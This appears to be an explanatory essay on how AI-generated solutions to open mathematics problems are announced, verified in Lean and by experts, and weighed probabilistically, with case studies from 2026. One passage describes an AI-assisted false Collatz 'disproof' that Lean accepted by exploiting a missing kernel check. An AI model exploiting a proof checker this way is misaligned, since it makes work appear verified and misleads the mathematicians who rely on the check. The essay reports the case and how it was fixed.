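# AI claims on open research problems: announcements, verification and calibration

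## What an announcement claims and how it is checked

An open problem is a question that the published literature does not completely answer. Mathematics has an endless supply of them, most of interest only to a few specialists. A problem becomes famous when its answer would matter to a whole field and good mathematicians have tried and failed for decades to find it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute picked seven such problems and offered a million dollars for solving each. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), the institute wanted important classic questions that had gone unsolved for many years, partly to show that the frontier of mathematics is open. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was posed in 1859 and remained open until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

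Companies that build AI models now regularly announce solutions to open problems, often before anyone outside the company has checked them. Here, an announcement means the first public statement that someone has solved a problem, whether in a post, press release, preprint or code repository.

A language model that answers an exam question correctly may only be repeating a solution from the text it was trained on. Open problems appeal to AI companies partly because they remove this doubt, provided they really are open. A list of open problems may include some that were solved without its keeper knowing, and in October 2025 several "solutions" to questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős turned out to come from older papers.

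In *Math 2.0*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives further reasons why the developers put mathematics ahead of other applications. Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, a proof needs no experiment, and a vast amount of the literature is digital. Tao adds that press releases give a skewed picture, since most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after heavy spending on computation. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, objecting that the companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark.

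### The claims inside one announcement

Consider an invented example. Neither the company nor the conjecture exists.

> "Our model has solved Tarrant's conjecture, a central problem of network theory that has been open since 1974. It found the proof on its own in two days, and Lean has accepted it. AI can now settle open problems."

These three sentences contain six claims, and each needs a different test.

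| Claim | Words that carry it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is correct | "Lean has accepted it" | A proof checker, or experts who read the proof |
| The statement is the intended one | "Tarrant's conjecture" | A specialist who compares the formal statement with the conjecture |
| The result is new | "open since 1974" | A literature search, and specialists' memory |
| The AI did it | "on its own" | Logs of prompts, human edits and choices |
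| The problem mattered | "a central problem" | Specialists' judgement, and later use of the result |
| The success is typical | "can now settle open problems" | A count of every problem the model attempted |

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, divides the evidence slightly differently but also concludes that strong evidence on one point does not make up for missing evidence on another, and that a label such as "solved" or "verified" hides the difference.

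A small error can invalidate a mathematical result. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and on 7 October it withdrew three of them because a sign error had broken a construction they all relied on.

Statement fidelity means that the formal statement somebody proved matches the problem people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The obvious two-line translation into Lean, the formal language that most of these proofs use, compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did,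 but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. A correct statement can also be narrower than a headline suggests. Jiang and colleagues point out that one OpenAI result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function excludes them from a certain region, which is much less than the full Riemann hypothesis.

A claim of novelty means that the solution, or its main idea, did not appear in earlier work. Finding an older paper that contains it refutes the claim, but a search that finds nothing can't fully prove it, because such a paper may be outside the collection searched or use different vocabulary.

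Autonomy is the degree to which an AI system produced a solution without human mathematical help. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case from August 2026 in which an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked a version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model did not prove it, but it raised the share of zeta zeros proven to lie on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%. If the hypothesis is true, all of them lie there. The employee left every mathematical choice to the model, which coordinated about sixty subordinate agents. Human mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, and reviewers targeted specific gaps. The AI can fairly be credited with the discovery, but not with all the work on the finished paper. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues want a history of interventions that shows who chose the problem, supplied definitions,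 corrected mistakes and wrote the text.

To judge whether a success is typical, readers need to know how many problems the system attempted, including unreported failures. An announcement of one solved problem can read the same whether the system attempted one problem or five hundred.

### Expert reading and peer review

The oldest check is to have someone who knows the field read the argument. Mathematicians write proofs in prose and leave out what a trained reader can fill in. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, contrasts this habit with David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of two earlier entries, "A" and "if A then B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who tried to submit an article written strictly that way. Readers therefore have to rebuild the missing steps, and errors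 in them can go unnoticed.

Reading a proof costs little money but takes time from the few people who can check it. A reader may find a fatal mistake in an hour, but vouching for a long proof requires reading all of it, which can take weeks or months. In an experiment by Gusev and Bernal Neira, AI agents wrote so many notes, drafts and proofs in a few weeks that the two estimated a full review would take months.

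Journal peer review is a formal version of the same reading. Before publication, an editor asks specialists, usually unpaid, to judge whether a paper is correct, new and important enough for the journal. These referees do not guarantee every line, and they seldom learn how many other problems the authors tried. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) was received by the journal in March, accepted on 23 June and published on 15 July 2025. That is quick for mathematics, where referees can take years to review a long proof of a famous result.

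### How Lean checks a proof

A machine-checked proof follows Hilbert's ideal of fully formal proof, with a computer doing the tedious work. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people, and now AI systems, write definitions, statements and proofs. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

The kernel is the central part of Lean. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, describes it as a program with only what is needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, much as an ordinary programming language treats "whole number" as a type and 7 as an expression of it. The kernel works out the type of the expression it receives and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

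In Lean, the theorem that the square of an even number is even works like a function that takes a number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n² is even. Anyone who applies it to 6 must supply a proof that 6 is even. A proof that 6 is positive has the wrong type, so the kernel rejects the step. Authors rarely write proof expressions by hand. They write short commands called tactics, which build the expressions. The kernel checks the resulting expressions, so a faulty tactic cannot introduce a false step.

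An author can still leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", or add an axiom that makes the theorem easy to prove. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes both. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes stricter checks and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes a file containing only the statement, and comparator checks whether the submission proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and only permitted axioms, and whether several separately written kernels accept the proof.

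The kernels themselves can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a question about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd ones by 3N + 1. Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the file exploited a missing check in the kernel, and that his team pushed a fix an hour after the bug was reported to them on 28 July. An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the file. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson took this as a reason to doubt independent checkers generally, and said he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replied that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and that the current version of nanoda already no longer had the bug.

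Paulson's point has less force now than it had in July, because Lean has since gained a kernel, con-leche, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts nothing inconsistent as long as the underlying set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this kernel and a translation into another programming language that guards against compiler faults. Breitner (2026), who supervised con-leche, adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked to.

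When several current kernels accept a proof, an error is more likely to be in the formal statement than in the proof. An expert can read the statement in minutes if Mathlib already contains the definitions it uses, but the work grows quickly if it doesn't. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and as of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

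Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise the separate objection that an AI system translating a prose proof into Lean may change the argument until it compiles, in which case Lean's check does not cover the prose. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This is a good reason not to treat the written paper as checked line by line, but the formal theorem still stands if its statement is right.

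Machine checking has become easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model formalise a paper. Very large proofs still need powerful hardware. Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. Once a proof compiles, the final check is fast. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, timed one kernel at 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche at under four minutes on 64.

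### Replication in the laboratory

A kernel can check a formal proof, but a claim about a drug or a material needs another team to make the substance again, with its own samples and instruments, and see whether it gets the same measurement. That requires materials, equipment time and wages, and it usually takes at least as long as the original experiment, anywhere from days to years. A failure is also harder to interpret than a rejected proof, because the second team may have made the mistake. In five theoretical areas, the agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran delivered drafts and proofs that a reader could start checking at once. In the sixth area, they could only propose laboratory experiments, which remained untested.

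### Verification lag and calibration

Verification lag is the time from a claim's announcement until competent outsiders have confirmed or refuted it. It must be measured separately for each claim. OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. Gusev and Bernal Neira record that outside review of the 166-page report, including the check of whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim, was still incomplete in late September, more than two weeks after the announcement.

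A specialist who remembers an older paper with the same result can refute a claim of novelty within hours. If no such paper exists, the search has no clear end, but confidence grows as more people look. Significance takes longer to judge, often years, because it depends on what other mathematicians do with the result.

Understanding a proof also takes longer than checking that it is correct, and announcements rarely promise it. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that the goal of academic mathematics is understanding rather than answers. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis one day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), before the work of explaining its ideas had begun.

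Until the lag runs out, a reader can hold a claim only with some probability. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen:

- Someone gives each of 100 announcements a 70% chance of holding up, and 70 do: well calibrated.
- Someone gives each of the same 100 a 95% chance, and 70 do: overconfident.

A single announcement can show almost nothing about a forecaster's calibration, since a 70% forecast allows for either result. The forecaster also has to define in advance what it means for a claim to "hold up". If the model's machine-checked proof of Tarrant's conjecture is correct, but someone finds a forgotten proof from 1981, the forecast "the model's proof is correct" would be right and "the model settled an open problem" would be wrong.

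## How much a bare announcement should change a belief

Mathematicians announced solutions to famous problems long before AI systems did, and some of those solutions were wrong. The record of those announcements can serve as a reference class, a set of similar past cases that helps estimate how a new one will turn out.

### Proofs that mathematicians announced

On 23 June 1993 Andrew Wiles ended a series of three lectures in Cambridge by announcing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nick Katz, one of the referees, worked through the manuscript and sent Wiles questions, which by September had led Wiles to a gap in his argument for a bound on the size of a certain group. He spent a year trying to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and was about to give up when he found a way around it on 19 September 1994. The *Annals of Mathematics* printed the corrected proof in May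 1995. Anyone who dismissed the proof in December 1993 was right that the manuscript was flawed, but Wiles already had most of what he needed to prove the theorem.

Grigori Perelman announced his proof of the Poincaré conjecture more quietly. The conjecture, from 1904, is that if every loop in a closed three-dimensional shape can shrink to a point, the shape is topologically a sphere. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute (2010), several distinguished mathematicians, including Poincaré, had tried to prove it, and each attempt had a flaw. Perelman posted three brief preprints between November 2002 and July 2003. Other mathematicians then spent about three years filling in the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott published their notes on a website as they went and completed them in May 2006, and John Morgan and Gang Tian posted a book-length account that July.

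In August 1998 Thomas Hales e-mailed dozens of mathematicians that he had proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Szpiro's *Proving the Proof* (2006) recounts that the news soon reached front pages around the world. The proof, which Hales had completed with Samuel Ferguson, depended on long computer calculations. According to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, a panel of twelve referees reported in 2003 that it was "99% certain" of the proof but could not verify all the calculations. The journal editor Henry Cohn, quoted in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017), said the referees had lacked the time and energy to check everything. The *Annals* printed a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in 2006.

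By then Hales had started a project called Flyspeck to produce a machine-checked version of the proof. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) he admits he began it out of frustration, to bypass the referees. Hales, Solovyev and Hoang (2014) announced its completion on 10 August 2014, sixteen years after the original e-mail. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), an ordinary processor takes about five hours to check the main statement, which reduces the conjecture to three large calculations.

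Other announcements failed within days. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a manuscript of about 100 pages claiming that P ≠ NP, meaning that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mathematicians and computer scientists examined it on blogs and a wiki and found serious flaws within about a week. One was that the argument relied on a property that some easy problems share with hard ones. At a conference in Heidelberg in September 2018, Michael Atiyah, who had won the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, presented what he called a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists who read the accompanying five-page paper found no working proof in it.

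| Claim | Announcement | Outcome | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | June 1993 | Gap, then a repaired proof | 3 months to the gap, 15 to the repair |
| Hales, Kepler conjecture | August 1998 | Correct | 7 years to first publication, 16 to the formal proof |
| Perelman, Poincaré conjecture | November 2002 | Correct | About 3½ years |
| Deolalikar, P ≠ NP | August 2010 | Serious flaws | About a week |
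| Atiyah, Riemann hypothesis | September 2018 | No valid proof | Days |

These five famous cases can't give a success rate, because nobody has counted the many manuscripts that specialists never answered. Critics exposed the two failures within about a week, while confirming Perelman's and Hales's proofs took years. An author's past achievements are a weak guide to whether a claim is correct. Atiyah's claim failed even though his record was as distinguished as that of any mathematician alive in 2018.

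### The Clay prize rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute requires a long wait before it awards one of its million-dollar prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which have applied since September 2018, set these conditions before the institute will consider a solution:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has published it.
- At least two years have passed since then.
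- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

Authors cannot submit a solution to the institute directly. To judge general acceptance, the institute may look at what independent researchers have written about the solution, which conferences have discussed it and what awards it has received. If it decides that the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. It can also share the prize with someone whose earlier published ideas were crucial. The institute may relax its conditions on the journal if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. This leaves some room for cases like that of Perelman, who never sent his preprints to a journal.

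These rules require acceptance as well as correctness, so a proof can be certain long before it qualifies. The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but kept to its principles, which include "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Even if a suitable journal had published the proof that day, the two-year wait would have run until December 2028, so the missing prize is not a sign of doubt.

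The Clay Mathematics Institute is willing to form a provisional view much earlier. Three days after OpenAI released its proof, the institute wrote in *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled", while describing its own process as "deliberately unhurried". Most readers also need a provisional view, and simple probability theory can help them form one.

### The probability that an announced solution is correct

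Suppose that an AI developer attempts a number of problems, checks each proposed solution itself and announces the ones that pass. Three quantities determine how far to trust the announcements:

- p is the share of attempts that produce a correct solution.
- s is the chance that a correct solution passes the developer's check.
- f is the chance that a wrong solution passes.

Out of N attempts, Np are correct, and the developer announces Nps of those. The other N(1 − p) are wrong, and the developer announces N(1 − p)f of them. To find the share of announced solutions that are correct, divide the correct announcements by all the announcements. N cancels, which leaves:

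**Probability that an announced solution is correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)**

A hypothetical developer makes 4,000 attempts, about the number OpenAI reported for its October 2026 release, and 8% of them, or 320, are correct. Its check passes 95% of the correct solutions, or 304, and 2% of the 3,680 wrong ones, or about 74. If the developer announces every solution that passes, about 80% of its 378 announcements are correct.

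The table keeps s at 0.95 and changes the other two numbers.

| Correct attempts (p) | Wrong solutions that pass (f) | Correct announcements | Wrong announcements | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 304 | 74 | about 80% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 304 | 4 | about 99% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 19 | 80 | about 19% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 19 | 4 | about 83% |

The developer uses the same check in the first and third rows. A reader who found its announcements on easy problems reliable, and trusted those on hard problems just as much, would be wrong about four times in five.

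The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Before the announcement, the odds that an attempt is correct are p / (1 − p). The announcement multiplies these odds by s / f, so this ratio measures how much a bare announcement should change a belief. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.02, the ratio is 47.5. For someone who checks nothing, s and f are both 1, so the announcement should not change the belief.

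Lowering f helps much more than raising s. In the first row of the table, a check that passed every correct solution would raise the share correct only from about 80% to 81%. A stricter check that rejected half of the correct solutions but let through only 0.2% of the wrong ones would raise the share to about 96%. The developer would lose many good results, which is one reason it may prefer a looser check than its readers would.

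Outsiders rarely know any of these numbers. A developer could estimate f by planting errors in correct proofs and counting how many its check misses. The value of p depends on both the model and the problem, and it can change quickly, so a reader who assumes it is the same as for the models of two years ago will dismiss too many true announcements. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports a 30% success rate for one model on 492 mostly obscure conjectures. Applying that rate to famous problems would lead a reader to believe too many false announcements.

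### Why harder problems need stricter checks

When p is lower, wrong solutions outnumber correct ones by more, so the check has to reject a larger share of them. In the invented example, if p falls from 8% to 0.5%, f has to fall roughly seventeen-fold, from 2% to about 0.12%, to keep the share correct at 80%.

For a famous problem, p may be far lower. Suppose a reader gives an attempt on such a problem one chance in 10,000 of being correct. If the developer's check passes 2% of wrong solutions, its announcement should raise the probability to only about one in 200. If the check passes only one wrong solution in a million, the announcement should raise it to 99%. A machine-checked proof can therefore justify believing a claim that nearly everyone had thought unlikely. For such a proof, f has to include the chance that the formal statement is not the intended one.

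Harder problems may also raise f, because the arguments tend to be longer and the developer's own staff may not be able to follow them. Developers may also make many attempts at the same problem. If a system can't solve a problem, and each wrong attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing the check, then the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With f = 0.001, it is still about 10%. A developer that stops at the first pass may never notice that it made enough attempts for a wrong one to get through.

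Adding more reviewers lowers f only if they make different mistakes. If one AI reviewer misses a fatal error 20% of the time, nine independent reviewers would all miss it about once in two million cases. But Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes, because similar models tend to miss the same errors. Two such votes would both miss the error 4% of the time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory paper that three AI systems reviewed over twelve rounds without finding anything wrong. OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu calls one of "our systems", then found an error.

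Automatic checks need testing too. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 optimisation models. A later audit by other agents found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the bounds passed a corrected check. Nobody showed that any of the other 81 bounds was false, but the program had accepted invalid justifications for about 30% of its certificates, and nothing in the original report showed this.

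### Unreported failures

The formula gives the chance that one announced solution is correct. It doesn't measure how capable the system is, and a list of successes can't either. Suppose one company attempts ten problems and solves five, and another attempts a thousand and solves five. If each announces only its successes, their announcements look identical, although the first company's system solves half of the problems it attempts and the second's solves one in 200.

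Adamczewski criticizes recent reports of AI success in mathematics for leaving out which problems the systems attempted and, usually, how much mathematicians guided the systems. Without knowing which problems were attempted, readers can't work out the success rate or the average cost of a solution.

In September 2026, OpenAI made an announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *OpenAI称破解数学“千禧年难题”* (王, 2026), the company's researchers had also been testing their latest prototypes on the other unsolved Millennium problems. Readers cannot tell from one announced success how many of those attempts failed, how long they ran or what they cost.

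Human mathematicians also leave out their failures. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for years, and if he had given up in 1992, few people would have known he had tried. But an AI system can make thousands of attempts in a short time, and its developer could publish a complete list of them with almost no extra work.

A machine-checked proof is no less correct if the developer doesn't list its failures. But the failures matter for judging the broader claim that AI can now solve problems of that kind, and for estimating p for the developer's next announcement.

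### Young claims

Critics have had little time to find errors in a new claim. Suppose a developer announces 100 results on the same day, 20 of which are wrong, and critics find half of the remaining errors every six months. They will have refuted 10 results after six months and almost 19 after two years. The developer's apparent failure rate will have risen from zero to almost its true value of 20%, even though the results haven't changed.

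The problem grows when announcements increase rapidly. Suppose instead that 20 of the results are two years old and 80 are one month old, and that a fifth of each group is wrong. Critics would have refuted only five or six of the 100 so far, so a simple count would give a failure rate of about 5%. A fairer method compares results at the same age, for example by measuring the share of each month's announcements that still stood a year later.

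The longer a single result goes unrefuted, the more likely it is to be correct. In the example, a claim starts with an 80% chance of being correct. If it is still standing after six months, the chance is 89%, and after two years it is 98%. These figures assume that people keep reading the proof. Critics refuted Deolalikar's claim within days because the problem was famous and many experts dropped other work to examine it. By contrast, Gusev and Bernal Neira mention the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory published in 2010. Other researchers used it widely, but no one found the gap in its proof for thirteen years. A later proof closed the gap.

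Early withdrawals set only a minimum for the number of mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of its October 2026 papers almost at once, but Liu reports that OSVerify also found mistakes the company's own model had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Some of the main results may still be true, because many mistakes in mathematics can be repaired, as the one in Wiles's proof eventually was.

Counting only the claims that experts have settled can create the opposite bias. Refuting a bad proof is quicker than confirming a good one, so the first verdicts on a group of conventional proofs will mostly be negative. Someone who looked only at those verdicts would conclude that nearly every announcement fails. Claims that a computer can check don't have this problem. Liu notes that when Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, others verified it in the proof assistant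 Isabelle within a day.

### Reasons to announce early

Mathematicians usually credit a theorem to whoever proves it first, so waiting to announce a result is risky. This pressure can build within days, as it did before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. According to 王, a rumour spread on 1 September 2026 that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had partly solved the problem with help from Anthropic's AI, and OpenAI then concentrated its resources on the problem. OpenAI had its result on 5 September. On 7 September, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper on a simpler case, fluids without viscosity, and a group that included Anima Anandkumar of Caltech published a result on the same case. OpenAI announced its result the next day.

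Terence Tao called Alpöge and Buckmaster's work remarkable, but in the same report he said he was growing tired of mathematical results announced through press releases and social media. He would rather see a technical preprint or a conference talk. A press release sets a public date for a claim but gives rivals and critics little detail they can use. In September OpenAI also said that its model had resolved more than 100 further open problems, before it had published any of the results. Outsiders could not check this until the papers appeared.

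Companies also have a financial reason to hurry. A solved problem is good advertising for a model and may help persuade investors that the company is ahead of its competitors. The prize money matters little. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the Navier–Stokes run cost OpenAI around a million dollars in computing, about as much as the Clay prize, which the company said it would not claim. Companies also benefit from an early headline immediately, while a correction may come months later and attract less attention.

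A developer also has a reason to wait, because a public retraction makes people less likely to believe its next claim. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of a proof, a retraction would do it four times as much harm as being first would do it good, and another month of checking would reveal any error. If it announces now, its expected loss from a retraction is 5% × 4, or 0.2 times the value of being first. If it waits, it loses that value only if the proof is correct and a rival publishes first, so its expected loss is 0.95 times the chance of a rival publishing within the month. Announcing now is therefore better only if that chance is above about 21%.

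Some researchers do wait for verification. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that Buckmaster and Alpöge held back another result, on a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened viscosity, because they hadn't finished verifying it.

Concern for reputation best discourages false claims when the problem is famous and a named person makes the claim. Experts will look closely at a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but an error in an obscure result may go unnoticed for years. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a company publishes results in bulk. Liu points out that OpenAI listed itself as the author of its October manuscripts and named no people.

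A good reputation can lead people to check a claim less. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky warned that readers hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they already accept. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured record is a better basis for trusting AI reviewers than a reputation. The same is true of companies that announce results, as long as the record includes their earlier claims and how those claims turned out.

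## Announcements that rest on human reading

When a proof exists only in prose, confidence in it depends on who has read it and how closely. In May 2026 OpenAI asked outside experts to check a single proof. In October it published 722 manuscripts at once and warned that some might contain errors.

### The unit-distance disproof

In 1946 Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. Any set of points can be enlarged or shrunk, so it is enough to count the pairs exactly 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 has almost 2n such pairs. Erdős got more by choosing a distance that occurs in many directions and shrinking the grid until that distance equalled 1. For example, on the grid of whole-number points, (0, 0) is 5 away from (5, 0), (4, 3), (3, 4) and nine other points. In a large grid, most points therefore have 12 neighbours at that distance, which makes nearly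 6n pairs.

In a larger grid, the same distance can occur in more directions, but the number of directions grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős's count is n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, and its exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any ε > 0, the count for every arrangement is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proved upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). In 1995 Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof of the conjecture.

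An internal OpenAI model found a disproof of the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortened version, which shows that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

The construction generalises Erdős's grid. If the grid point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi, then a step of length 1 is a complex number of absolute value 1. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems, called number fields, in which each number has f different complex values. These values act as coordinates, so the numbers can form a lattice, a regular grid in a space of f complex dimensions. The argument then runs as follows:

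1. Find many steps, meaning lattice points whose coordinates all have absolute value 1.
2. Take every lattice point whose coordinates are no larger than some bound R. Adding a step to a point that is not too near the edge gives another point in the set.
3. Keep only one coordinate of each point. This puts all the points in the ordinary plane, and any two that differed by a step are now exactly 1 apart.

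The set has at most A^f points and at least B^f/2 unit distances, where A and B do not depend on f. If B is larger than A, the exponent is roughly log B / log A, which stays above 1 however large f becomes. Erdős's grid always has f = 1, and the new idea was to let f grow.

B exceeds A only if the number fields supply enough steps without spreading the lattice too thinly. A 1960s theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides an infinite sequence of suitable fields. In the mathematicians' version, the prime number 101 splits into more and more factors along this sequence, and combinations of the factors give the steps. The resulting exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

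### How the experts checked it

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the algebraic number theory it used. Timothy Gowers heard of the result from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck in a video call, and the next morning he and his future co-authors received an email about it. Bloom had listed the problem among ten outstanding Erdős problems on 16 April, and he wrote that he had not expected a solution a month later. The experts therefore probably learned of it in mid-May, days before the public announcement, which *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) dates to 20 May.

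The paper has nine authors, but not all of them checked the whole proof. Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail, and he discussed AI capabilities instead. Bloom called the model's original proof "completely valid" and said that people had improved it significantly. One improvement came from Will Sawin, who saw after reading the proof that one prime was enough where the model had used several. The complete proof in the paper takes about four pages, which also made it much easier for other mathematicians to check.

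Mathematicians began to build on the result at once. On 21 May someone asked on the website MathOverflow what the best possible exponent was, and the first answer came two days later. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin had already raised the exponent to 1.014114. That is still far from the upper bound of 4/3.

According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the exposition. Bubeck told The Washington Post that the model was general, not fine-tuned for mathematics, and had worked without human input. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. The disproof is therefore strong evidence that the model could solve a famous problem,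 but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

Experts disagreed more about what kind of ability the proof required than about its quality. Bloom thought people had missed it because a mathematician was unlikely to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, persist with other number fields, and also know enough class field theory to see that suitable fields exist. The model did all of this. Bloom would still have been somewhat more impressed by a proof of the conjecture, which would probably have required new geometric tools.

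Gowers at first misheard Bubeck and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample. To explain his relief, he proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might include "look for a counterexample" and the advice to try number fields of increasing degree. He guessed that an expert would need a shorter series for it than for Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem. But he also said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and he did not expect AI progress in mathematics to level off.

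Other AI systems soon found similar arguments. Liu notes that within days Anthropic reported a slightly weaker disproof by its model Claude Mythos. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through 15 rounds of exploration without internet access. The system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. This fits Gowers's guess that the proof needed few hints, though the people who ran the system already knew that the conjecture was false.

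### A manuscript that experts read after its release

On 23 August 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that an internal version of Claude had produced under his direction. It answers a question Heinz Hopf asked in 1947, whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Such a structure covers the sphere with overlapping patches, each with three complex coordinates, that fit together by the rules of complex calculus. The manuscript constructs a family of these structures.

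According to Liu, others explained and checked the proof, with P. Engel writing a self-contained exposition and B. Alexeev formalising the proof in Lean. In notes from November, Liu still wrote that the experts found the construction plausible and that scrutiny was continuing.

### The October 2026 release

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts in a GitHub repository on 6 October. It grouped them into 372 families of results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of those problems, OpenAI published results for about 9% of them. Some of the manuscripts might be wrong, so this figure is not a success rate.

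The claims ranged widely. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. One claim is that computers can multiply two n × n matrices in roughly n^(9/4) steps. Another is that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. Others concern problems close to the Riemann hypothesis.

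About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. The rest relied on prose proofs. Buzzard found that some of the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem, so those results also relied on prose. According to the repository's introductory file, the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Liu estimates that about half of the work was unverified at release.

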